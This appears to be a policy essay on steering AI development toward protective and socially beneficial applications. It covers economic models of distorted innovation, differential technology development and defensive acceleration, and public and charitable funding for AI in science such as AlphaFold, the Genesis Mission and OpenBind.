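A protective application can benefit society more than it costs to build and still lose money for its developer, as the imaginary outbreak monitor did. Economists often cite such externalities to argue that governments should fund more research. But profit can also steer research towards the wrong technologies, and a larger research budget would not correct that. Several groups have therefore proposed particular kinds of AI tools to build sooner, and ways to speed them up.

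### How profit can misdirect research

Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, models two technologies that do similar jobs, such as electric engines (technology 1) and petrol engines (technology 2). Write μ for the markup on a technology's products, so that a μ of 0.5 means a price 50% above the cost of production. Write τ for the harm that progress in the technology does to outsiders, as a share of what it adds to output. Researchers follow profit, so they respond to μ and ignore τ. The best ratio of technology 2 to technology 1 for society then differs from the ratio that the market produces:

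best ratio / market ratio = [(μ₁/μ₂) × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

Here σ measures how easily one technology can replace the other, and δ measures path dependence, or how much past progress in a technology makes further progress in it easier. The formula applies when δσ is below 1.

For engines, Acemoglu estimated σ at 2.73 and δ at 0.19. If only climate damage within the United States is counted, τ for petrol engines is 0.13. If markups are equal and electric engines do no harm, the ratio is 0.87 to the power of 5.7, or about 0.45. The socially optimal amount of petrol technology, relative to electric, is therefore less than half what the market produces, although the harm is only 13% of the benefit. The effect is so large partly because extra research on petrol engines makes them easier to improve, which attracts more research.

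| Technologies compared | Source of the distortion | Best ratio / market ratio | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation and tools that help workers | Workers who lose good jobs earn less afterwards | 0.82 | 1% of consumption |
| Treating disease and preventing it | Markups of 170% on treatment and 46% on prevention | 0.43 | 5–6% of health spending |
| Petrol and electric engines | Climate damage in the United States | 0.44 | 2–3% of consumption |
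| Petrol and electric engines | Climate damage worldwide | close to zero | – |

Acemoglu calls these results suggestive, because the harms and markups are very uncertain. The health estimate also relies on how research responds to the burden of different diseases, since detailed data on preventive and curative inventions does not exist. But the health result is consistent with Budish and colleagues' finding that companies neglect cancer prevention.

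Making companies pay for the harm would not solve the whole problem. Acemoglu argues that the move to clean energy would be slower and more expensive with a carbon tax alone than with a tax plus direct support for clean research, because fossil-fuel research already has a head start. For AI, this suggests the liability rules Catalini and colleagues favour would work better alongside direct support for protective research.

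Governments might be worse than the market at choosing which applications to speed up. Acemoglu accepts that companies are better at experimenting and that governments have often backed the wrong industries. But he argues that officials can measure a markup or an externality without knowing which invention will succeed. For example, a government could pay a fixed amount for every serious software flaw that anyone repairs and let companies work out how to repair them, though someone would still have to check that the flaws were serious.

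Prestige can distort research too, although Acemoglu does not try to measure this. Many AI researchers see matching human performance as the field's greatest achievement, which may draw them towards automating jobs instead of helping people do them.

### Steering AI to help workers

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask how governments could guide innovation towards better-paid jobs. They find that steering is worth more when the social safety net is less efficient.

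Suppose one AI tool would raise total income by $100, with owners gaining $130 and workers losing $30. Another would raise it by $60, with owners gaining $20 and workers $40. If the government can move money from owners to workers at no cost, the first tool can leave everyone better off. A transfer of $70 leaves workers $40 ahead and owners $60 ahead. But if delivering each dollar to workers costs owners $2, because of administration and tax avoidance, the same transfer costs owners $140 and leaves them $10 worse off, so the second tool is the better choice. In an earlier version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) derive the extreme case, in which redistribution is costless and there is no need to steer technology.

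As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefit of steering rises, then falls. When AI starts to push wages down, a tool that makes workers more productive can help them a lot. Once machines can do almost everything more cheaply, such a tool adds little to anyone's pay, and governments should rely more on redistribution. Korinek and Stiglitz think steering should then aim increasingly at human well-being. A tutoring tool might still be worth supporting because people enjoy learning, even if what they learn no longer affects their wages.

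Korinek's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* (Institute for New Economic Thinking) contrasts driverless vehicles, which could replace millions of drivers, with headsets that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. Governments could favour the headsets by taxing labour less, taxing tools that only replace workers, and considering the effect on jobs when they fund research. Korinek also wants workers' representatives to have a say in which technologies companies adopt.

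### When the harm could be catastrophic

These economists mainly want to protect workers. Some of their conclusions change when the externality is a risk of catastrophe.

Governments can compensate people who lose their jobs, but not the victims of a pandemic that kills most people, so redistribution after the event cannot replace steering for the worst risks. The benefit of steering also comes from preventing harm rather than raising wages, so it need not fall as labour loses value, and may even grow as AI becomes more powerful.

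Liability is also a weaker incentive, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but its owners expect to lose only $10 million, so they have a reason to spend only up to that much on prevention, a hundredth of what it would be worth to society.

However, the size of the externality is much harder to measure. Acemoglu could use studies of lost wages and climate damage, but nobody has records of past AI catastrophes. One reasonable expert might put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 1%, which would change the right subsidy tenfold. Officials would have to rely more on their own judgement, which weakens Acemoglu's reply to the objection that governments choose badly.

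The two goals can also conflict. A tool that repairs software without human help reduces risk but may replace programmers, while a tool that helps people check AI's work could serve both goals. The economists' models mostly describe the long-run mix of technologies, but a catastrophe may depend on whether a defence arrives a few months before or after an attack.

### Differential technology development

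In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this emphasis on timing into a general strategy. He proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies safer. Bostrom doubted that anyone could completely ban a technology with large commercial potential, and thought people had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but one breach could be fatal if the technology is a tiny self-copying machine that destroys the natural environment. In biology, his strategy would have researchers work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

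Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* illustrates the idea with an alternative history. People could have invented vaccines before they made long sea voyages, and vaccines might then have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas after Europeans arrived.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) turned the strategy into advice for governments, charities and companies. It suggests looking across a whole set of technologies for chances to change their relative timing, either by delaying the risky ones or by advancing three kinds of protective technology. It presents this as one way to generate policy options, which people should then judge more broadly. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the approach but keeps the three kinds. The table's historical examples are Sandberg's, and its last column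 applies the idea to AI that finds software flaws.

| Kind | How it reduces risk | Historical example | Example for AI that finds flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the risky technology | Code locks on nuclear weapons | Training a model to refuse to write attacks |
| Defensive technology | Protects people without modifying the risky technology | Encryption that resists quantum computers | A tool that repairs the flaws |
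| Substitute technology | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels | A tool that can repair programs but can't write attacks |

The code locks also show that inventing a safety technology does not ensure that people will use it properly. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, took many years to adopt them fully, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

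### Which technologies are protective?

The strategy works only if people can tell in advance which technologies will reduce risk, and past predictions have sometimes been badly wrong. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on avoiding radar reflections because they saw no military use for it. American engineers later used it in designing a stealth bomber.

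Sandberg tells both stories but thinks people can sometimes predict a technology's risks. A risk may follow from a technology's defining feature. Physicists knew that nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, so they could foresee a nuclear bomb's destructive power before anyone built one. People can also extrapolate when a technology improves gradually, or watch its effects when it spreads slowly, as cars did.

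AI only partly meets these conditions. Benchmarks can show models gradually improving at finding flaws, but a new product can reach millions of people within weeks. Sandberg also considers general-purpose technologies unusually hard to judge. Predictions should therefore be more reliable for a single application, such as a tool that screens DNA orders, than for a more capable general model.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) points out that well-informed people can disagree about whether a given technology is defensive. A missile shield, which seems defensive, may make a country more willing to strike first because it can block retaliation. Attackers could vaccinate their own side before releasing a disease. Opinions also change with time. In 2002 Bostrom recommended getting superintelligence early, partly because it could help people build defences against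 nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would see work on superintelligence as a way to reduce risk.

Nielsen advises reassessing each project regularly and getting independent opinions from different sources. It would also help to ask what happens if only one group has the technology. A missile shield is dangerous largely because one side can use it to protect itself from retaliation. A published fix for a widely used program gives nobody that kind of advantage, because it protects everyone who installs it, including the author's rivals. A tool that finds flaws in other people's software does give its users such an advantage, so its developers would need to control who can use it.

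This objection is a good reason to be careful with broad labels, but it doesn't rule out the whole strategy. Choosing a research budget always involves some prediction about its effects, and a funder who ignores risk still affects it.

Nielsen also notes that the strategy assumes the solution to problems caused by technology is more technology, which gives more power to the people who build it. If the best protection against an outbreak is more nurses, a funder looking only for AI applications will miss it.

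### Defensive acceleration

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related strategy in the essay *My techno-optimism*. According to IFP, the essay responds to two dangers. New technologies could cause a disaster, and so could attempts to control them, if those attempts destroyed democratic values or concentrated power. Buterin's answer was a large research programme on defences that don't require central control, an approach known as defensive acceleration, or def/acc.

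Buterin's examples include cleaner indoor air to prevent infections, cryptography that lets people prove a fact without revealing their private data, and Community Notes, which lets social network users add corrections to misleading posts. A building's owner can install an air filter without asking a government, and the filter works against diseases nobody has identified yet.

The concern about control rules out some tools that Bostrom favoured, such as surveillance, which he listed among the technologies that could reduce many risks at once because it would make regulations easier to enforce. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. They disagree mostly about whether people should fear a small group with a weapon more than a government that can watch everyone.

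*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence because defences would have to work in every area where an attack could be catastrophic. If there were six such areas, each with an independent 90% chance of getting an adequate defence, the chance that all six would get one is about 53%.

This is a strong argument against light regulation with defence as the only safeguard, but a much weaker one against building defences. If one of the six areas has a 50% chance of an adequate defence, the overall chance is 30%, and raising that area's chance to 90% adds 23 percentage points to the overall chance. The paper accepts that defensive acceleration could still avoid some risks.

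### Forethought's list of AI tools

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published in March that year, applies this thinking to particular AI applications, in three groups.

Epistemic tools would help people understand what is happening and what might come next. They include forecasting systems, fact-checkers that also rate how reliable other AI systems are, and assistants for difficult philosophical questions.

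Coordination tools would help groups reach agreements and keep them. An AI negotiator could use both sides' confidential information to search for a deal without revealing either side's information to the other. An AI arms inspector could check whether a country is obeying a treaty without leaking its other military secrets, which might make inspections acceptable to governments that now refuse them.

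Risk-targeted tools would deal with specific dangers. Forethought's examples are automated safety research, better information security to prevent the theft of powerful models, and systems that screen DNA orders or detect new diseases.

Forethought chose these groups because people have to identify a problem, agree on a response and then carry it out. In 2026 it followed the list with design sketches, which describe individual tools more concretely for people who might build them.

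Forethought also suggests four ways to speed up a tool. For the imaginary outbreak monitor, they might look like this:

- **Data and tests:** A charity pays for a public set of past clinic records, marked to show which weeks had real outbreaks. Developers can train on some of the records and test their monitors on the rest.
- **Better use of existing models:** Engineers connect a general model to clinic databases and give it a procedure for investigating unusual results. The next model may make this work unnecessary, but it could still be valuable if an outbreak comes first.
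- **Computing power:** An AI company or government reserves chips for the monitor. Forethought expects this to matter more as AI does more of the research.
- **Barriers outside AI:** Someone builds a simple interface, solves the privacy problems and prepares health districts to use the reports.

Several of these proposals may be needed together. Suppose the public records cut the monitor's development cost from $25 million to $15 million, and a shared laboratory service halves the cost of checking each report to $100. The net gain per report rises from $95 to $195, or $15.2 million over 78,000 reports, just enough to cover the development cost. Either change alone would leave a shortfall, because the monitor would earn only $7.4 million towards a cost of $15 million with just the records, and $15.2 million towards $25 million with just the laboratory service.

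Forethought thinks people might bring obviously profitable or fashionable tools forward by only weeks or months, and tools that the market neglects by many months or even years. It thinks nobody could bring an important application forward by decades. Even a few months could put a defence ahead of an attack, provided market forces don't cancel the gain. On this basis, Forethought recommended in 2025 that about 30% of people working on existential risk focus on such tools, and expected that more than half might eventually do so.

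Forethought recognises that coordination tools can cause harm. They could help a small group take power. A tool that makes promises binding would also make threats binding, so a government could commit to a devastating attack unless its rival gives in, and several governments might race to make such a threat first. People could also lock in a decision before they are wise enough to make it.

The risk-targeted tools are easier to defend. Sandberg cites research showing that technological fixes work best when they act directly on the cause of a problem and people can agree on whether they worked. A system that blocks an order for the DNA of a dangerous virus meets both conditions. A forecasting system helps only if the right people believe its forecasts and act on them. Its benefits could still be larger, since good forecasts would help with dangers nobody has yet listed, but funders should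 be less confident about those benefits.

### Speeding up AI as a whole

Work on a protective application might also speed up the development of more dangerous AI. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) answers this concern differently depending on the application.

A negotiation tool has little to do with making models more capable. It could attract investment to AI by adding to excitement about the field, or slow other AI work by drawing talented people away from it, but Forethought expects the net effect to be very small. The amounts of money involved support this, since a $20 million project would add less than 0.01% to the $344.7 billion that private investors put into AI in 2025.

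Automated research tools are different, because a method that helps AI do one kind of research may help with others. Forethought says people should weigh the benefit of having such a tool sooner against the benefit of more time before very powerful AI arrives. This is the right comparison, but it is hard to make because two people can agree about everything a tool does and still disagree about whether to build it, if one values an extra month of preparation far more than the other.

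Faster progress might even favour defence. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes this argument with a simple model, in which large organisations use the newest science for protection and small groups, the likely attackers, are T years behind. If science grows at rate g, then

defensive capabilities / offensive capabilities = (s / o) × (1 + g)^T

where s and o measure how often science produces defensive and offensive capabilities. Suppose s and o are equal and small groups are 20 years behind. The ratio is 1.5 if science grows by 2% a year and 2.7 if it grows by 5%. Faster growth increases the large organisations' lead, even if science produces more weapons than defences.

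AI could reduce this advantage by giving small groups early access to new capabilities. If it gives them half the capabilities they would otherwise lack, the ratios fall to about 1.2 and 1.5. If it gives them all of those capabilities, faster science does not change the ratio.

The model depends on large organisations being the defenders, but governments have built the most destructive weapons so far. It also leaves out the time needed to install a defence, which faster science may not shorten. The argument therefore gives some reason to doubt that faster science is always more dangerous, but little reason to stop choosing between applications.

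### The Launch Sequence

*The Launch Sequence* is IFP's collection of proposed projects in science and security. One proposal, *The Great Refactor*, would use AI to translate widely used open-source software into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common security flaws. IFP also wants AI tools that check whether scientific results hold up when someone repeats the study, and the market gives companies little reason to build them.

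Proposals to speed up protective applications include public investment, new kinds of research funding, fewer regulatory delays, and the release of unused scientific data held by government agencies and universities. The Institute for Progress (IFP) points out that the United States has shaped technologies before, by keeping nuclear research secret, paying for public gene-sequencing data through the Human Genome Project, and speeding up COVID-19 vaccines through Operation Warp Speed.

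IFP would use different strategies for different dangers. In computer security, where fixes can spread quickly, speeding up defences may be enough. In biology, where defences could spread more slowly than the worst diseases, IFP also wants to make dangerous tools harder to get, for example by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders and verify their customers. This approach is more convincing than a general preference for defence because it accounts for how long each defence takes to deploy.

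IFP also warns against starting some projects too early. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, but doing this today for all the software that runs power grids and other essential services would be extremely expensive. Suppose it would cost $1 billion, almost all for inference. At Epoch AI's rate of decline, the same work would cost about $77 million a year later. Governments could use that year to speed up procurement, so they can install the new software as soon as it is ready. Waiting is risky, though, because attackers' costs also fall during that year.

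IFP proposes tracking what the newest models can do, including those that AI companies use only internally, to decide when to act. If an unreleased model showed signs that it could help someone make a biological weapon, a government might stockpile protective equipment and start testing wastewater for new diseases.

IFP criticises differential technology development for focusing only on risk. It cites a list by Jacob Trefethen, who funds global health research, of medical technologies that together would save about 3.6 million lives a year, including a tuberculosis vaccine for adults. Each month of delay would mean about 300,000 more deaths. Bostrom's definition covers beneficial technologies in general, so the criticism applies better to people who reduce the idea to "defence before offence". The criticism is still useful for assessing any plan to slow AI down, because a delay that prevents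 some deaths may also cause deaths by postponing new treatments and vaccines.

### Speeding up protection or slowing down danger

Forethought gives two main reasons for focusing on speeding up useful applications. First, almost everyone supports them, while trying to slow a technology turns its developers into opponents. Second, speeding up is easier, because one group can build a tool without anyone's agreement, while one determined developer can defeat an attempt to slow a technology.

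When many funders can each act alone, a good project is more likely to be funded, but so is a dangerous one. If 20 funders independently consider a good project and each has a 20% chance of recognising its value, the chance that at least one funds it is 99%. If they consider a dangerous tool and each has only a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it protective, the chance that at least one funds it is 64%. Being able to act alone is therefore an advantage only for projects that are clearly protective. For dual-use tools, funders should share their evidence and take each other's objections seriously.

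Attempts to slow a technology down can also succeed. Nielsen compares an imperfect ban to the lock on a front door, which won't stop a determined burglar but is still worth having. Sandberg reviewed past restrictions and found that they work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can make and enforce the decision. In 1995, for example, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle. The US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed, because code is easy to copy and many people wanted encryption.

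Training a leading AI model takes a huge number of chips, and a single company, ASML, dominates the market for the most advanced machines used to make them, which makes development easier to restrict. But demand for AI is enormous, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has published the weights. Restrictions are therefore more likely to work before release than after.

Slowing down can also make protective work more effective. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology whose harms may be harder to fix once many people use it. Suppose researchers have a 5% chance each month of finding a fix while use is limited, and a 2% chance once it is widespread. Their chance of finding one within a year is 46% if use stays limited and 22% if it is already widespread. Waiting also gives people time to learn how dangerous the technology is.

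Forethought agrees that slowing risky developments should be part of the effort, but considers it less promising and less neglected than speeding up protective ones. That is probably right for a programmer who can build a security tool but has no influence over governments. It is less convincing for a government, which can require DNA companies to screen orders, restrict the most dangerous models and fund defences at the same time. Shifting the field's effort towards protective tools could also weaken regulation. If 30% of the people who work on existential risk move to building tools, some will leave work on regulation, and AI companies could cite the new tools as a reason to avoid limits on their most dangerous models.

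## Public and charitable money for AI in science

A government or charity that wants an application sooner can pay for data and tests that companies won't produce themselves. The best precedent is AlphaFold, software that predicts the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, built it, but trained it on data collected across five decades, mostly with public money. Several governments and charities now hope to repeat this in other sciences.

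### What public money did for AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Scientists often have to grow crystals of the protein and fire X-rays at them, usually with a large machine that a government has built.

In 1971 a group of crystallographers founded the Protein Data Bank to share protein structures. It began with seven structures at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government lab. Each entry lists the positions of a protein's atoms in a standard format, and journals later required researchers to deposit new structures as a condition of publication.

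By 2020, when DeepMind finished the second version of AlphaFold, the archive held about 170,000 structures. Its American managers estimate that an average structure costs about $100,000 to determine, or about $17 billion for the whole collection. That figure is rough. Drug companies paid for some of the structures, and many are slight variations on others, so a developer could have managed with fewer. Even a tenth of that cost would be nearly three times what Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company, raised from outside investors in 2025.

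Public money also supported CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest that has tested predictions of protein structure every two years since 1994. The organizers ask laboratories for structures they have found but not yet published. Teams receive only the amino acid sequences and predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. Nobody can train on the answers or look them up, which prevents the kind of cheating that makes other AI benchmarks unreliable.

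CASP's main score is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position. P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If the four percentages are 70, 90, 98 and 100, the score is their average, 89.5. The organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory result.

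For the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score stayed around 40 or below in the ten years to 2016. DeepMind entered in 2018 and scored just under 60. It then redesigned its system and scored 87 in 2020, with a median of 92.4 across all proteins in the contest.

DeepMind contributed a new network design, a full-time team of engineers and scientists, and Google's computing power. Training the final network took a few weeks on 128 processor cores, so that run cost very little compared with the data. DeepMind published the code in 2021 and later worked with the government-funded European Bioinformatics Institute to release predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker of the University of Washington, who designs new proteins.

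AlphaFold could hardly have been built by 2020 without the public data, because no comparable collection existed. But the data and the contest had been open to every university for years, and none had solved the problem. It is uncertain how much DeepMind sped up the solution. Baker's laboratory released RoseTTAFold, a program that was nearly as accurate, in July 2021, but it had heard DeepMind describe its approach about seven months earlier and so already knew that the problem could be solved.

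So public spending can strongly affect which applications become possible first. AlphaFold is weaker evidence that officials can choose an application and get it built sooner. The crystallographers wanted to understand proteins, and for most of the archive's history nobody was collecting structures to train AI. Governments have also paid for many archives that have not led to anything like AlphaFold.

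CASP, the publicly funded part of this success, was also fragile. In 2025 the journal *Science* reported that it was close to shutting down because its grant from the US National Institutes of Health had run out.

### The Genesis Mission

The largest attempt to do this deliberately is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched in November 2025. The US Department of Energy leads it, because the department runs 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The mission's aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, which would require about 7% growth a year.

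IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* describes the mission's two main parts. One is a shared platform of datasets, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories. The other is a set of projects on 26 challenges, from fusion energy to cleaning up nuclear waste.

Officials describe the aim in different ways, which makes it hard to test. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) refers to doubling "R&D output". A country can double output by doubling spending, but productivity rises only if each dollar or researcher produces more. IFP recommends choosing fewer challenges and setting a numerical target for each, and points out that the Manhattan Project, to which the administration compares the mission, had one goal. One of the 26 challenges already has clear targets: to deliver nuclear reactors twice as fast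 and cut their operating costs by more than half.

By July 2026, more than 15 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to AI in science. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) lists some of the commitments. The Department of Energy was providing over $250 million for research awards, and NASA expected to contribute over $100 million in the next few years. The Department of Defense planned to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget. If all the defence money counts towards the $5 billion, it makes up about 30% of the total. Much of the money was only planned, because it depended on budgets that Congress had not yet passed.

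Companies have promised a further $2.5 billion in forms such as computing, access to models and tokens, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Google announced its part, $40 million in tokens and cloud credits, in July. These gifts may cost the companies much less than their stated value, since a company can give away spare capacity and count it at full price. Scientists who build their work around a company's models may also become its customers. The gifts therefore favour research that suits models already on sale, but IFP expects many of the challenges to need specially built ones.

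### How the department chose projects

In March 2026 the Department of Energy invited teams from national laboratories, universities and companies to apply for $293 million. First-phase awards would range from $500,000 to $750,000, and second-phase awards from $6 million to $15 million over three years (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). The department received more than 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

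The Department of Energy selected 278 projects in July, or about one in 18. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports that they went through a merit review. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The largest will receive $60 million over three years to make nuclear facilities faster to build and cheaper to run. That is about a fifth of the total funding, so the other 277 average less than $900,000 each. The department still has to negotiate the awards and can withdraw an offer.

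In October the Department of Energy added 12 second-phase projects, worth $159 million, and six first-phase projects. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the first-year total as 297, although the 278 earlier projects and these 18 add up to 296.

One of the new projects follows AlphaFold's example closely. A team led by the University of California San Diego will make the database of RNA structures five times larger, so that developers can train models on it. RNA, a molecule related to DNA, folds into shapes as proteins do, but far fewer of its structures are known. The commercial purpose is to engineer crops and microbes. Other projects are building a simulation of a fusion device, software to design enzymes, and a system to run particle accelerators.

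IFP's advice suggests that the RNA project is a better fit for the government than some of the others. Companies have led in building scientific AI models and spend far more on computing than the department can, but they have no particle accelerators and few reasons to give their data away.

After its first year, the mission had a platform, about 70 organisations in its consortium and nearly 300 selected projects, but few results to report. Darío Gil, the department's Under Secretary for Science and the mission's director, said in October that the second-phase teams had "already demonstrated what is possible". No evaluation has yet shown that the mission sped up any discovery, but it would be unreasonable to expect one, because most teams had been selected only a few months before.

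### Does Genesis take money from other research?

Scientists worried from the start that AI would crowd out other work. Cho, a reporter for *Science*, wrote in late 2025 that the Department of Energy's new office for AI and quantum computing might take parts of its Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. The White House's 2027 budget request then proposed large cuts to the Office of Science. The total in this table comes from the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, and the research figures come from the Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for more funding.

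| | 2026 budget | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Science, total | $8,240 million | $7,139 million | −13% |
| Major research programmes | $2,637 million | $1,747 million | −34% |
| Computer science | $85 million | $51 million | −40% |
| Applied mathematics | $75 million | $59 million | −21% |
| Earth and environmental science | $255 million | $29 million | −89% |

The request also included $1.2 billion for the new AI and quantum office, mainly for three supercomputers. This money would come from hydrogen energy projects that Congress had already funded rather than from the Office of Science, according to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026).

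Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The budget figures cannot show whether officials took money from particular projects. But IFP found that most of the money for the first $320 million of platform awards, and for the call for projects, came from the department's regular budget. Only some was new money from the 2025 tax and spending law. Unless the department's budget grows, spending on Genesis leaves less for other research.

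The same is true across the government. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the $5 billion will come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. The White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, a one-year cut almost as large as all the Genesis commitments together. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that the awards were worthwhile but could not replace the NSF, which paid for decades of the research behind today's AI.

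Congress may refuse much of this. The year before, the White House asked for a 14% cut to the Office of Science, but the office received about $8.2 billion. Wilkinson reports that both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion request for 2027, and that a Senate draft allowed up to about $467.8 million for work related to Genesis. In late November the department was still operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary law. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding".

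Genesis may also displace less research than critics fear, because part of it continues existing work. IFP says the challenges come largely from existing projects at the national laboratories. Suppose the department gives $300 million to Genesis projects but would have spent $180 million of it on much the same work anyway. The programme then takes only $120 million from other research, but it also adds only $120 million to AI for science, so it speeds up discoveries less than $300 million of new funding would. To estimate the effect, an evaluator would need to know what each laboratory had planned before the mission began.

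### Smaller programmes in Europe

Britain has a programme modelled more directly on the Protein Data Bank. In June 2025 the government promised £8 million to OpenBind, a project based at Diamond Light Source, the national X-ray facility near Oxford. OpenBind aims to produce about 500,000 measurements of how drug-like molecules attach to proteins, around 20 times as many as scientists had collected in the previous 50 years. AlphaFold made it much easier to find a protein's shape, but predicting how strongly a drug will attach to the protein is still hard.

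The grant works out at £16 per measurement. Diamond's robots can test thousands of compounds on crystals of the same protein, which is much cheaper than finding a new protein's structure, but the project will probably still need more money. Its success should be easy to judge by testing whether models trained on the data predict unpublished measurements more accurately than models trained without it.

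In November 2025 the European Union started a pilot called RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), with €107 million to connect researchers with computing, data and training. Because RAISE is broader than OpenBind, it may help more fields, but it will be harder to tell what its money achieved.

Both programmes have far smaller budgets than Genesis. A small budget matters less when it pays for something many people can reuse. For example, any developer can train models on OpenBind's results without paying to produce them again.

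### Charitable funds

Charities can act faster than governments and do not need a legislature's approval. They have been active in mathematics, where AI companies make little money directly. In September 2025 the AI for Math Fund awarded $18 million to 29 projects. The charity Renaissance Philanthropy runs the fund with money from the trading firm XTX Markets. The projects include software that helps mathematicians write proofs a computer can check, and datasets for training AI to write them.

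Charitable money also supports Lean, the language in which AlphaProof wrote its proofs. Lean began at Microsoft, and a charitably funded non-profit has developed it since 2023. Volunteers built its main library of formal mathematics. Like the Protein Data Bank, Lean and its library are shared resources that a company can use without having paid for them. Nobody has estimated how much later computer-checked mathematics would have arrived without the charities. AI companies had their own strong reasons to work on mathematics and might have paid for Lean if nobody else had.

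In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion, five times the federal commitments to Genesis, with no deadline. The money is meant to improve health and cure diseases, partly by creating open health datasets, and to fund "AI resilience", which means technical protection against risks from AI. The foundation's wealth consists mostly of its share of OpenAI, about 26% at the time, so its ability to fund this protection depends on OpenAI's commercial success.

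How the foundation divides its money between the two purposes will strongly affect which applications it speeds up. Drug companies already spend heavily on new treatments, but few customers will pay for protection against an attack that has not happened. A dollar for resilience is therefore more likely to fund something that would not otherwise exist, provided the foundation can find good projects.

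### More papers, narrower topics

The largest study of AI's effects on science suggests that AI benefits individual scientists more than science as a whole. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers published since 1980.

Researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. On papers that experts had labelled, it scored 0.875, where 1 means that it found every AI paper and flagged no others. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

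Hao and colleagues mapped each paper to a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and compared how widely equal-sized samples of papers were spread. The papers that used AI covered a range of topics 4.63% smaller than the others. There was also 22% less engagement between papers that built on the same piece of AI research. The researchers think AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data, where it works best.

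These comparisons do not show that AI caused the differences. Ambitious scientists with large teams may be quicker to adopt AI, and they would have published more than others even without it. The narrowing is harder to explain this way, but it is also small. It was measured in samples of equal size, so AI could still increase the total range of topics if it lets scientists write many more papers. Most of the period studied came before today's language models, which can work on questions that have no large dataset.

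The study shows why Genesis needs a better measure than the number of papers. If half of all scientists adopted AI and those scientists then published 3.02 times as many papers, the total would double. The mission could claim to have reached its goal even if the extra papers contained nothing important.

AlphaFold may instead have widened the range of topics that scientists study. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and that these were more likely to be unlike any known structure. Keen users may again differ from other researchers, and Google DeepMind, which publicised the analysis, has an interest in the result. But a tool that covers nearly every known protein could plausibly let biologists explore neglected ones. If so, funders can reduce the narrowing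 of topics by paying for data in fields that have little, as the RNA project does.

Neither study shows whether government grants worked. No published study compares Genesis projects with similar projects that did not receive money, and there is no such study of OpenBind, RAISE or the AI for Math Fund. The studies of AI users are a poor substitute, because many scientists use AI without a special grant.

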